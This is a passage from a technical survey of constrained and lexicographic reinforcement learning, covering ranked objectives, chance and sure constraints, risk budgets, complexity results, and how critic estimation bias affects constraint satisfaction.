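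Tercan and Prabhu adapted REINFORCE, a basic method of this type, to ranked objectives. After each episode, their algorithm estimates each objective's gradient, the direction of parameter change that would improve that objective fastest. It then picks the highest-ranked objective still short of its threshold and moves the parameters along that objective's gradient. If the move would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm first tilts the direction until it lies within a cone around the higher objective's gradient. A narrower cone protects the higher objective more. If no direction lies within all the cones, the update stops.

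They tested the method on the two kinds of problem where thresholded Q-learning fails, with ten training runs on each:

| Top-ranked objective | Runs that reached 90% success |
|---|---|
| Limit the penalties collected along the way | 7 of 10 |
| Reach the goal, with bad squares ranked second | 4 of 10 |

The method can therefore find policies that thresholded Q-learning cannot, but on the second maze it failed more often than it succeeded. In a third test, on a tree with six objectives, success depended strongly on the width of the cone. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the objectives are smooth and concave in the parameters and that the steps are small enough. Under these conditions, each update improves the current objective without lowering the satisfied ones, until no update direction can do so. Neural-network policies do not generally meet the concavity condition.

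Other policy-gradient methods have stronger convergence results. Skalse and colleagues train on all the objectives together, with faster learning for the higher-ranked ones, and use Lagrange multipliers to preserve performance on those. They prove that the result is as good, locally or globally, as the underlying single-objective algorithm allows. For one version with two-layer networks, the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. These results are for strict rankings, not thresholded ones. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) project gradients one after another, as Tercan and Prabhu do, in a form that works with any policy-gradient algorithm for continuous spaces. They prove that their method converges and give a lower bound on how much it improves the policy.

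### Ranking whole policies

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) compares complete policies without using action values. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. When a car merges onto a motorway, for example, avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a three-second gap. Each rule has an acceptable threshold and a risk measure, such as an expected value or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. A policy's excess risk on a rule is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it does not. The method compares policies by their excess risks in order of priority, which is the thresholded lexicographic order.

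This ranking cannot contain cycles. In the left–right example, with a limit of 0.85 and a start in state 1, always going right has an excess risk of 0 and always going left has an excess risk of 0.036, so going right ranks higher whichever policy the controller used before. Wongpiromsarn proves that an optimal policy exists if the policy parameters lie in a closed, bounded set and each risk changes at no more than a known rate as the parameters change.

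The known rate also allows a search with guarantees. The algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes and evaluates the policy at the centre of each. If that policy has a risk of 0.08 and the risk elsewhere in the box differs from that by at most 0.02, every policy in the box has a risk of at least 0.06. The algorithm can then discard the whole box if the threshold is 0.05 and it has already found a policy that meets that threshold.

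The algorithm keeps splitting the remaining boxes until its computing budget runs out. It then returns a policy and, for each rule, an upper bound on the difference between that policy's excess risk and the lowest excess risk among the candidates left by the higher-ranked rules. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. But halving a box along every dimension produces 1,024 smaller boxes when a policy has ten parameters, so the method suits controllers with few parameters and not neural networks with thousands of weights.

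### Constraints that must hold on every run

An optimal policy may not exist if a constraint must hold surely (on every possible run, including runs with probability zero). Yamauchi and Tei (2026) study this for controllers with finite memory in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*. In their simplest example, a controller can toss a fair coin repeatedly and succeeds when it lands heads, but the constraint forbids tossing forever. A controller that stops after N failed tosses succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−N), which is about 99.9% for ten tosses. Allowing one more toss always increases this probability, so the optimal value is 1, but no permitted finite-memory controller attains it.

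An expected cost cannot express this constraint. A run in which every toss fails has probability zero and adds nothing to the expected cost, so a controller that never gave up would appear to meet a threshold of zero. The zero-threshold proof is still valid for violations that happen at a particular step, because in a finite problem any possible violation of this kind has a positive probability. The proof does not cover a requirement that something must eventually happen or stop.

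Yamauchi and Tei also compare the difficulty of two questions for a broad class of such constraints and an environment that may act as an opponent. The first is whether some finite controller can reach a given target, such as 99%. They prove that this question is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. The second is whether any finite controller attains the best possible value when that value is not given in advance. This question is harder still, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

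## Feasible but sub-optimal solutions, and what closes the gap

A lexicographic controller applies its thresholds in every state, takes the same action whenever it returns to a state, and does not track the risk it has already run. Each of these features can make a feasible policy sub-optimal for the constrained problem.

### Limits on average and limits from every state

The usual constrained problem averages over starting states. If D(s) is the probability of starting in s, and V(s) is the policy's expected constraint cost from s, the average constraint is

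Σ D(s) V(s) ≤ K,

and the every-state constraint is

V(s) ≤ K for every s.

A policy that keeps every V(s) at or below K also keeps their average at or below K. The reverse does not hold, because a low risk from one state can offset a high risk from another. Geibel therefore expects methods that impose the constraint from every state to produce feasible but sub-optimal policies.

Suppose a delivery robot has a violation limit of 5% and starts half its trips at a harbour and half at a station. From the harbour, a safe route costs 10, and a risky route costs 2 but has a 10% chance of a violation. The only route from the station is safe and costs 3.

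| Requirement | Choice at the harbour | Average risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | always risky | 5% | 2.5 |
| 5% from every start, coin tosses allowed | risky half the time | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% from every start, no coin tosses | always safe | 0% | 6.5 |

A lexicographic controller with exact critics rejects the risky route because its constraint value of 0.1 exceeds the threshold of 0.05. This leaves the controller with an objective value of 6.5, where lower is better. Choosing between the routes by coin toss would lower this by 2, and averaging the constraint over the start states would lower it by another 2.

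Whether the saving from averaging is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. Under the average constraint, every trip from the harbour has a 10% risk, so people who live there face twice the stated limit. The average also depends on how often each start occurs. If the harbour's share of trips rose to 60%, the same policy would have an average risk of 6%, which is above the limit. Whether a policy meets the every-state constraint doesn't depend on these shares.

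### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Each deterministic policy has one risk and one expected cost, so it is a point on a graph of cost against risk. Choosing between two policies at random can give any point on the line between them. Schmid and colleagues prove that, with one constraint, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies can reach any achievable combination of cost and risk.

In the ten rooms, a deterministic robot can make at most two fast moves, which leaves part of its 5% risk allowance unused. A robot that makes three fast moves on 54% of its runs and two on the rest has a risk of exactly 5%, and its average cost for a completed crossing is 17.46 instead of 18.

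A controller can randomize once, before the run, or again in every state. Shen and colleagues study randomization in every state, with a chance constraint that must hold from every safe state. They prove that some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state, with probabilities that depend on the state. If the constraint allows no risk, some deterministic policy is optimal.

They also describe a practical version that mixes whole policies. An existing safe-learning algorithm trains one policy for each of many randomly drawn risk limits, and a linear program then picks two of these policies and the probability of using each. The mixture is strictly better than a single policy when reward grows increasingly fast as the limit loosens. For example, if the best deterministic rewards are 0 at 0% risk, 1 at 5% and 10 at 10%, an equal mixture of the 0% and 10% policies earns 5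 at an average risk of 5%.

Randomisation averages risk over coin tosses, much as the average constraint averages it over starts. If the toss at the harbour selects the risky route, that trip has a 10% risk. A designer who must justify each run separately may therefore prefer the more expensive deterministic policy.

### Geibel's comparison of four methods

In 2006, Geibel compared four ways of solving constrained problems. Each has a parameter that the designer adjusts until the resulting policy is feasible.

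| Method | How it works | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LinMDP | Solves a linear program for the whole constrained problem, using known transition probabilities | Limit on expected cost |
| WeiMDP | Runs Q-learning on a weighted sum of reward and constraint cost | Weight |
| AugMDP | Adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises states in which it exceeds the limit | Penalty |
| RecMDP | Uses the capped recursion of Gábor and colleagues | Cap |

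Only LinMDP can produce randomised policies, which a weighted sum never selects uniquely.

Geibel generated 20 random problems with 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which actions with high rewards also tended to have high costs. For each method, he varied the parameter and plotted reward against the probability of exceeding the cost limit. LinMDP gave the best results. To Geibel's surprise, WeiMDP came close, because the linear program's policies rarely randomised. RecMDP was acceptable but less stable. AugMDP was clearly the worst, and several changes to its learning strategy did not help.

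Geibel compared the methods qualitatively, judging the curves by eye, and published the curves for five problems that he chose as favourable examples. He tested RecMDP only with limits on cost, although its inventors designed it for minimum gains. He notes that one can construct problems in which LinMDP beats WeiMDP, and the harbour is such a problem if the 5% limit applies only to trips that start there.

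AugMDP's failure is the most instructive result, because its state includes the accumulated cost, which a policy needs to know to keep a run's total within a limit. Geibel blames the much larger state space and the rounding of accumulated costs into intervals. With N intervals and runs of up to T steps, a discounted problem has N × T times as many states, since the state must also include the time.

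### When no policy is feasible

When no policy meets all the limits, the order of the constraints decides which action the controller takes. Suppose a reactor has a 5% limit on the probability of a temperature violation, another 5% limit for emissions, and three possible actions:

| Action | Temperature risk | Emissions risk | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vent closed | 8% | 0% | 1 |
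| Open the vent | 4% | 20% | 3 |
| Open the vent and add coolant | 3% | 12% | 9 |

No action or mixture of actions meets both limits. If temperature has priority, the lexicographic controller rules out keeping the vent closed. Of the two remaining actions, it chooses opening the vent and adding coolant, which has the lower emissions risk. If emissions have priority, it keeps the vent closed.

Randomisation still helps here. With temperature first, a controller can keep the vent closed 40% of the time and otherwise open it and add coolant. Its temperature risk is then exactly 5%, its emissions risk falls from 12% to 7.2%, and its average cost falls from 9 to 5.8. With emissions first, keeping the vent closed 58% of the time brings the emissions risk to 5% and cuts the temperature risk from 8% to 5.9%, but raises the average cost from 1 to 4.33.

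The every-state constraint can be infeasible even when the average constraint is feasible. Suppose the harbour's safe route closes, leaving the risky route and a detour with a cost of 50 and a 9.9% risk. The risky route still meets the 5% limit on average. But neither route meets the limit from the harbour, so the lexicographic controller uses its fallback and takes the detour. The detour costs 48 more than the risky route and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

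### What a policy has to remember

Some constraints, like the driver's toll budget, require the running total of a cost to stay within a limit at every moment of every run. McMahan and Zhu (2024) study these constraints in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a car has four litres of fuel for two stages. The first stage uses one litre or three, depending on traffic. On the second, a fast road uses three litres and a slow road uses one. A policy that tracks the fuel used can take the fast road after light traffic, but one that doesn't must always take the slow road, however valuable the fast one is. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without the cost history can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

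Randomisation has no advantage under such a constraint. Every action a randomised policy might take must keep the total within the budget, so a deterministic policy can take the most valuable of them. However, the best achievable value can jump when the amount of the budget an action uses changes slightly. For example, if the fast road used 3.01 litres, it would never fit within the budget.

Memory can also matter when the limit applies to expected future cost. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected cost from each moment onward to stay within a limit that depends on the current state, whatever has happened before. This prevents low early costs from offsetting a dangerous later stretch, such as a robot's passage through a crowd.

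In their example, a process starts in state A or B with equal probability and moves to state C. There, one action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the other has no reward or cost. The limit on future cost is 0 from A and 1 from B and C. A policy that depends only on the current state must always forgo the reward, because a run from A may not incur any cost. A policy with memory can still take the reward in runs from B.

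Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes, for each state, the set of reward and cost pairs that a feasible policy can achieve. It starts with a set that contains every possible pair and repeatedly removes those that no action and continuation could produce within the limits. It rounds the values to a grid so that the process ends. If no pairs remain for the starting state, no feasible policy exists. At run time, the controller stores one target pair and updates it at each step. This pair summarises the whole history, so memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

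### Carrying the remaining risk budget

The robot in the ten rooms exceeded its limit because the threshold rule gave it a fresh 5% in every room. A controller can avoid this by treating the remaining allowance as part of the state. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general form of the method. In state s with budget b, the controller chooses an action a and a budget b(s′) for each possible next state, subject to

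c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b,

where c(s, a) is the expected constraint cost of the present step. If every later choice obeys the same rule, the expected total cost stays within the initial budget.

In the ten rooms, a fast move has an expected constraint cost of 0.02, and the robot reaches the next room with probability 0.98. Starting with a budget of 0.05, its budget after one fast move is

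(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0306,

and after a second it is

(0.0306 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0108.

A third fast move would need a budget of at least 0.02, so the robot moves slowly from then on. Its total risk of falling is 3.96%. The division by 0.98 is necessary because each new budget applies only to runs in which the robot has not fallen.

The choice of b(s′) also explains the difference between the average and every-state constraints. Before a trip starts, the delivery robot can split its budget of 0.05 into 0.1 for the harbour and 0 for the station, since the average is still 0.05. It can then take the risky route at a cost of 2. The every-state constraint would allow 0.05 at each place, and the robot would not need the share at the station.

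Budgets also resolve the left–right example, where the threshold rule switched endlessly between two policies. An agent with memory can go left on its first visit to state 1 and right on every later visit. This meets the limit at a cost of 1.85, compared with 2.99 for always going right.

With a single constraint, a budget also repairs the test based on exact Q*. Let V*(s) be the lowest Q* in state s. The controller may take any action with Q*(s, a) ≤ b, and on reaching s′ it sets its new budget to

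b′ = V*(s′) + (b − Q*(s, a)) / γ.

Since b′ is at least V*(s′), the next state always has an admissible action. The Bellman equation for Q* gives

E[c + γb′] = Q*(s, a) + b − Q*(s, a) = b,

so the expected discounted total never exceeds the initial budget. In the ten rooms, this rule gives budgets of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which again allow two fast moves. It needs only the critic's outputs, not the transition probabilities, and a change of limit changes only the initial budget. The constraint critic therefore needs no retraining.

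This repair guarantees feasibility but not the lowest primary cost. If a slow move in the tenth room cost 6 instead of 2, a robot with an ordinary primary critic would use up its budget in the first two rooms and complete the crossing at a primary cost of 22. Saving one fast move for the tenth room would reduce this to 18. The primary critic must take the remaining budget as an input to plan that far ahead. The repair also does not work with several constraints, because separate critics can still rely on incompatible later actions, as in the quick-heating reactor.

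### How hard the exact problems are

Choosing budgets is difficult because an action may lead to many states, and each could receive any share of the budget. McMahan shows that a single step of the calculation includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

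McMahan's algorithm processes the possible next states one at a time and tracks the total assigned so far. It rounds that total up to a multiple of a small unit, which limits the number of cases. In polynomial time, it finds a policy whose reward is at least that of the best feasible policy and whose constraint cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. A designer who cannot accept any excess can tighten the limit by ε first, but the reward is then only guaranteed to be at least that of the best policy under the tighter limit.

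The method assumes known transition probabilities, finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints. An extension to continuous states may also lose up to ε in reward. McMahan gave the first polynomial-time approximations for chance constraints and for deterministic policies under several expected-cost constraints. Both problems had been open for more than a decade.

| Problem | Difficulty |
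|---|---|
| Expected-cost limits, randomised policy | Polynomial time by linear programming |
| One expected-cost limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard, but McMahan's approximation applies |
| Two or more expected-cost limits, deterministic policy | Finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, but the approximation applies |
| Limit on the probability that total cost exceeds a budget | NP-hard even with randomisation, but an approximation can relax both the budget and the probability by ε |
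| Running total never above a budget | NP-hard, but McMahan and Zhu approximate it if single costs are not too large and the budget may be exceeded by ε |
| Limit on future cost after every history, policy without memory | NP-hard even to approximate closely |
| The same limit, policy with memory | Gan and Mandal approximate it in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |

In the last two rows, allowing more policies makes the problem easier. If policies can use memory, the algorithm can handle each history leading to state C separately instead of finding one rule that suits them all.

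### One bit of memory for a chance constraint

A limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set is much easier to handle than a limit on the distribution of total cost, because the controller only needs to track whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid and colleagues' 2023 algorithm adds this one bit to the state, which at most doubles the number of states in a finite system.

The algorithm adds a penalty λ to the cost of a run, once, if the run becomes unsafe, and uses dynamic programming to minimise the total. It lowers λ if the resulting policy is safer than required and raises λ otherwise. Each trial halves the interval that contains the right value. Finally, the algorithm mixes the policies from the two ends of the interval in proportions that give exactly the required safety. After M halvings, the excess cost is at most 0.25 × 2^(−M) times the width of the initial interval.

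The algorithm first computes the highest safety that any policy can achieve. If this is below the requirement, the problem is infeasible. The guarantees assume a known model, a finite horizon and some continuity conditions. For continuous systems, the calculation also needs an approximation such as a grid.

Schmid and colleagues compared this with an earlier method, based on the union bound, that applies the penalty at every unsafe step. They used a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost positions lay inside an unsafe region. For a required safety of 60%, their policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the earlier method. For 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. On a different map with a requirement of 90%, tuning both methods to the same true safety narrowed the gap, with costs of 7,260 and 7,580. The union bound therefore adds the most unnecessary cost when the tolerated risk is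 large.

In 2024, Schmid and colleagues replaced the search for λ with linear programming, which leaves no excess cost. This version also covers tasks in which the system must reach a target, with or without avoiding unsafe states on the way. It assumes that a feasible policy exists, which the designer can check by first computing the safest policy.

### Policies that fail on purpose

In both simulations by Schmid and colleagues (2023), the optimal policies exploited constraint violations. In the vehicle simulation, the optimal policy was to continue through the unsafe region once the vehicle had entered it. In the fishery simulation, the stock had to stay above a minimum with 75% probability, but the optimal policy was to try to catch all the remaining fish when the stock was at high risk of collapse.

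*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One has zero cost and always fails. The other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost tosses a fair coin to choose between them, so half the time it takes the action that always fails.

Their alternative leaves the cost of failed runs out of the objective because, for example, a crashed drone's battery use does not matter. In the small example, always trying is then optimal and succeeds 50% of the time. Tossing the coin scores equally well, so a further optimisation selects the safest of the tied policies.

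If the objective ignored only the cost of unsafe runs, a controller could improve its score by crashing whenever a run's cost became high. The method therefore also allows the objective to exclude safe runs with high costs, provided that the remaining safe runs still meet the required probability. This requires the state to include the cost accumulated so far.

Schmid and colleagues tested both formulations on a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 60%. They solved each on a grid, and they also trained neural networks with reinforcement learning for the new formulation. These are the average costs of the successful runs:

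| Environment | Standard objective, grid | New objective, grid | New objective, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Obstacle with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Scattered balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs had an average cost below 1 because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point and gave up. Under the new objective, most failures happened while the robot was taking a risky shortcut.

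The learned policies are a more encouraging result for state augmentation than Geibel's AugMDP, because the networks found working policies even though the state included the accumulated cost. But in three of the four environments, their successful runs had 14% to 32% higher costs than those of the grid method, and they never used the slit. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, whereas the grid method needed less than two minutes for each value of λ. The main reason to use the networks despite these drawbacks is that a grid becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows.

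The training procedure was itself lexicographic. It first trained the networks to reach the target safely from anywhere, then reduced the reward for safety until the success rate fell to about 60%. Schmid and colleagues suspect that starting from the safest policy left the robot with overcautious routes.

### Constraints with no end date

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) extends the one-bit method to a system that must stay safe forever with a stated probability. This requirement can be met if the chance of a first violation shrinks fast enough over time, for example when the disturbances fade as the system settles.

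Their state includes the bit for past safety, a marker for the first violation, and the current discount factor. The discount factor is needed because the primary cost is discounted and the risk is not, so the best action can depend on the time. A neural network learns the lowest achievable sum of cost and penalty for each state and value of λ. This function does not depend on the risk limit, so one trained network can serve several limits, with a different λ for each.

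The basic algorithm finds λ for a given limit by adjusting it step by step, like other Lagrangian methods. If no policy is feasible from the starting state, λ grows without bound. Otherwise, Cordiano and colleagues state that the algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is feasible and optimal, so no mixture is necessary.

That claim is too strong. The proof assumes that the risks of successive policies converge, and they need not. Consider only trips from the harbour, with a limit of 5%. When λ is below 80, the risky route is best, and its 10% risk raises λ. When λ is above 80, the safe route is best, and its risk of 0 lowers λ. The penalty λ converges to 80, but the policy keeps switching between the two routes. At 80 the routes tie, so a deterministic policy must either break the limit or take the safe route at a cost of 10. An equal mixture of the two meets the limit at a cost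 of 6.

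## What approximation error does to the constraint

A trained critic is never exact, so suppose its output Q̂(s, a) is within ε of the true value for every state and action. A controller that takes the action with the lowest estimate then incurs an extra cost of at most a fixed multiple of ε. But a lexicographic controller compares the estimate with a threshold, so even a tiny ε can change the primary cost by any amount.

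### The greedy-policy error bound

Take a single cost with true values Q*, and let V*(s) be the lowest Q* in state s. The controller acts greedily, meaning that it takes the action b with the lowest estimate. If a is the action that is really best, then

Q*(s, b) ≤ Q̂(s, b) + ε ≤ Q̂(s, a) + ε ≤ Q*(s, a) + 2ε = V*(s) + 2ε.

Each action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is a slack of 2ε per step, which adds up over a run to

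expected total cost ≤ V*(s₀) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Singh and Yee (1994) proved this bound for Q-learning in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. They also proved a version for critics that estimate the value of a state instead of an action. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) restates the state-value version for costs as 2γε/(1 − γ) and describes the bound as probably loose.

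With γ = 0.995, the bound on the loss is 400ε. If each violation counts as 1, discounted totals range from 0 to 200, and the threshold for a 5% violation rate is 10. An error of 0.025, only 1/8,000 of the range, can therefore cause a loss as large as the threshold.

A simple example shows that the loss can be this large. Suppose a plant has one state and two actions, one that never violates the constraint and one that violates it with probability 0.05. Their Q* values are 0 and 0.05. A critic that outputs 0.025 for both has an error of only 0.025, but it makes the two actions tie. If the controller breaks the tie in favor of the second action at every step, it violates the constraint in 5% of steps, with a discounted total of 0.05/0.005 = 10.

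Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted value and still be far from succeeding at the task. At γ = 0.995, a violation that is certain to occur more than 740 steps ahead changes the value by less than 0.025, so a critic with an error of that size could miss it.

In a lexicographic controller, the greedy bound applies to the fallback for the first constraint. Errors also build up in the rule that carries the remaining risk budget from state to state. At each step, that rule uses the critic once to deduct its estimate for the chosen action from the budget and again to set the budget for the next state. The two errors can add up to (1 + γ)ε per step, so the expected total can exceed the initial budget by (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.025, this is 9.98.

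### Small errors near a threshold

When a controller minimises a single cost, an error of up to ε in its estimates can lead it to choose an action whose true cost is at most 2ε above the minimum. A threshold test gives no such bound, because an error in the critic for one cost can change how much of another cost the controller incurs.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and a robot has two routes:

| Route | True constraint value | Primary cost |
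|---|---|---|
| Short | 9.99 | 2 |
| Long | 1 | 50 |

With exact values, both routes satisfy the constraint and the robot takes the short one. If the constraint critic outputs 10.01 for the short route, an error of 0.02, the robot takes the long one and its primary cost rises from 2 to 50. If the long route had a primary cost of 5,000, the same error would raise the robot's cost to 5,000. No bound of the form "a constant times ε" can limit this increase, because the routes' primary costs are unrelated to their constraint values.

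An underestimate does less harm to the quantity tested than an overestimate. If the short route had a true value of 10.01 and an estimate of 9.99, the controller would admit it and exceed the threshold by 0.01. In general, a wrongly admitted action exceeds the threshold by at most ε.

With several constraints, the jump can also affect the lower-ranked ones. If a slight overestimate excludes the last action that meets the first constraint, the fallback ignores all the other constraints.

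### Tightening the threshold

A designer who knows ε can test the estimate against K − ε instead of K, so that any action that passes has a true value of at most K. This stricter test may reject acceptable actions with true values between K − 2ε and K. Actions with true values of at most K − 2ε always pass, because their estimates are at most K − ε.

Suppose K = 10 and ε = 0.5, so the tightened threshold is 9.5, and three actions are available:

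| True constraint value | Primary cost | Possible estimates | Passes at 10 | Passes at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 1 | 9.8 to 10.8 | sometimes | never |
| 9.2 | 4 | 8.7 to 9.7 | always | sometimes |
| 8.8 | 7 | 8.3 to 9.3 | always | always |

With an exact critic, the controller would take the second action, at a primary cost of 4. With the plain test, it sometimes takes the first action and exceeds the limit by 0.3. The tightened test always prevents this, but the controller sometimes has to take the third action, which raises the primary cost from 4 to 7.

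Tightening becomes impractical when the threshold is small. Limiting the run risk to 5% over 200 steps required a threshold of 0.018. With ε = 0.02, the tightened threshold would be negative. If the critic's outputs are never negative, no action meets that threshold and the controller uses its fallback in every state.

The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the critic estimates. If the critic approximates Q*, passing a tightened test ensures only that some later behaviour would keep the cost within K, which was not enough to protect the robot in the ten rooms. If the critic is within ε of Q^π for the controller's own policy, and every action the controller takes passes, the tightened test bounds the controller's cost. In both cases only underestimates of cost are dangerous, so a one-sided error bound is enough.

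### Why the minimum is too low

A cost critic tends to err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating cost. Its training target contains the minimum estimate over the next actions, and taking the minimum tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 9 in three cases out of four and 11 only when both errors are positive, so its average is

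3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 11 = 9.5.

Each estimate is correct on average, but the minimum of the estimates is on average 0.5 too low. With five actions, the number of forces available to the cart, the average minimum falls to 9.06.

The bias then spreads, because each target becomes part of the estimate for an earlier state. If errors of ±0.01 lower the minimum by 0.005 in every state, the bias B converges to the solution of B = γ(B + 0.005). At γ = 0.995, B is about 1, which is a tenth of the threshold.

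Errors need not be random to make the minimum too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a bound for a state in which all m actions have the same true value and the errors sum to zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is C, then, in cost form, the lowest estimate is below the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whatever causes the errors, including a network that is too simple or has seen too little data.

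Q-learning usually maximises rewards, and errors in the estimated values bias that maximum upward, so the literature calls the problem overestimation. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa use the same word and warn that the problem could prevent their controller from delivering the requested probability. They are right that it matters more for a threshold test than for ordinary control, but the critics in their controller take a minimum over costs, so the bias makes violations look rarer than they are.

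Their results indicate how much a large underestimate could matter. Raising the allowed violation rate from 5% to 15% raises K from 10 to 30, which admits the same actions as keeping K at 10 and lowering every constraint estimate by 20. At the higher rate, the force critic's share of decisions rose from 11% to 27%, and the cart spent much more time out of position.

But the bias of the minimum is only one source of error. In the 5% controller, the position critic erred in the opposite direction. Because it controlled most steps when K was 10, it must have greatly overestimated future violations.

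Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in agents trained with two established constrained-learning methods. They compared the cost critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found the estimates consistently and significantly too low in several environments. These methods adjust a policy towards lower estimated cost instead of taking an explicit minimum over a few actions, but the adjustment similarly favours actions whose cost is underestimated. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in a standard Lagrangian method.

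### Raising the cost estimates

One remedy is to train several cost critics and use their disagreement as a margin. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) takes the mean of the critics' outputs, adds k times their standard deviation and compares the result with the cost budget. For example, five critics with outputs of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.63. With k = 2 the result is 10.3, so the action fails a limit of 10. This tightens the limit separately for each action, by the most where the critics disagree most. But critics trained on the same data can make the same error, so their spread is not an upper bound on ε.

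*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses critics that predict the distribution of future cost as a set of quantiles. The method pools the quantiles from all the critics and discards the lowest ones before computing the training target, so discarding more raises the target further. It also uses the critics to keep exploration within a cost limit, but Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that this fails when the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

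Gao and colleagues instead raise the estimates only near known danger. Their method stores unsafe states from recent experience and adds a cost to any state that resembles them, with a weight that falls if the estimates become too high. This brought the average bias close to zero and reduced violations in navigation and running tasks. When they replaced the added cost with a constant, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So a larger safety margin during training does not always produce a safer policy, because it also changes what the agent learns to do.

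### What double Q-learning corrects

Taking the minimum selects the next action and estimates its value in one step. Double Q-learning separates the two by training two critics, one to select the action and the other to supply its value for the target. In the example with two actions of cost 10, the second critic's errors are independent of the selection, so the average target is 10 instead of 9.5.

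The correction is exact here only because the actions are equally good. Suppose their true costs are 10 and 11, with the same errors of ±1. The first critic selects the worse action a quarter of the time, so the average target is 10.25, compared with 9.75 for a single critic. The true minimum is 10, so double Q-learning overestimates it by 0.25, and the single critic underestimates it by the same amount. Overestimating cost is safer for a constraint, but it can exclude acceptable actions.

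In reward form, this opposite bias is an underestimate. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can create several non-optimal solutions where learning may settle. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) adds that either bias can be significant, and that its size depends on the problem and cannot be controlled by the designer.

The deep version, Double DQN, removes less of the bias. It selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with the frozen copy, so it needs no second critic. But the copy is an earlier state of the same network and shares many of its errors. If the two had identical errors half the time and independent errors otherwise, the average target in the first example would be 9.75. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions on different batches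 of data, with each learning from the other. This method reduced the bias further and outscored Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used Double DQN in their simulations. It changes how the critics learn, but the controller still compares one critic's estimates directly with the threshold, and this test also selects for underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true constraint value of 10.5, the maximum allowed is 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each action passes half the time, so at least one passes with probability 99.9%. The estimates are unbiased, but every action that passes has an estimate that is too low. If these actions also have the best estimates on the primary objective, the controller will choose one of them.

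### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that depend on the amount of data instead of assuming a known ε. Its method learns from a fixed dataset, without further trials on the plant, and applies the ranking during training. The first stage trains a policy network to minimise the constraint cost. The second stage continues training the same network to maximise reward, with a penalty on constraint cost that grows when the estimated cost exceeds the limit K. Both stages keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. A version for several constraints has one cost-minimising stage for each, in order of priority.

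The critics learn only from actions in the dataset, which avoids taking a minimum over actions the data do not cover. An asymmetric training loss is meant to prevent underestimates of the cost.

The safety bound states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the policy from the first stage has an expected constraint cost of at most

K + O( c √(M (d L log d + log(1/p))) / ((1 − γ)² √N) ).

Here c is the largest cost of one step, d is the number of network weights, L is the number of layers and N is the number of recorded transitions. O omits a constant factor. A second bound of the same form limits how far the final policy's reward falls short of the optimum.

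M measures how well the data cover what the policies do. Every policy under consideration must visit each combination of state and action at most M times as often as the data-collecting policy did. If a policy takes an action in 1% of its steps and the data contain it in 0.01%, M is at least 100 and the error term is at least ten times as large as with M = 1. If the data never contain the action, M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This condition is hard to meet with data from a plant whose operators have always kept away from its limits.

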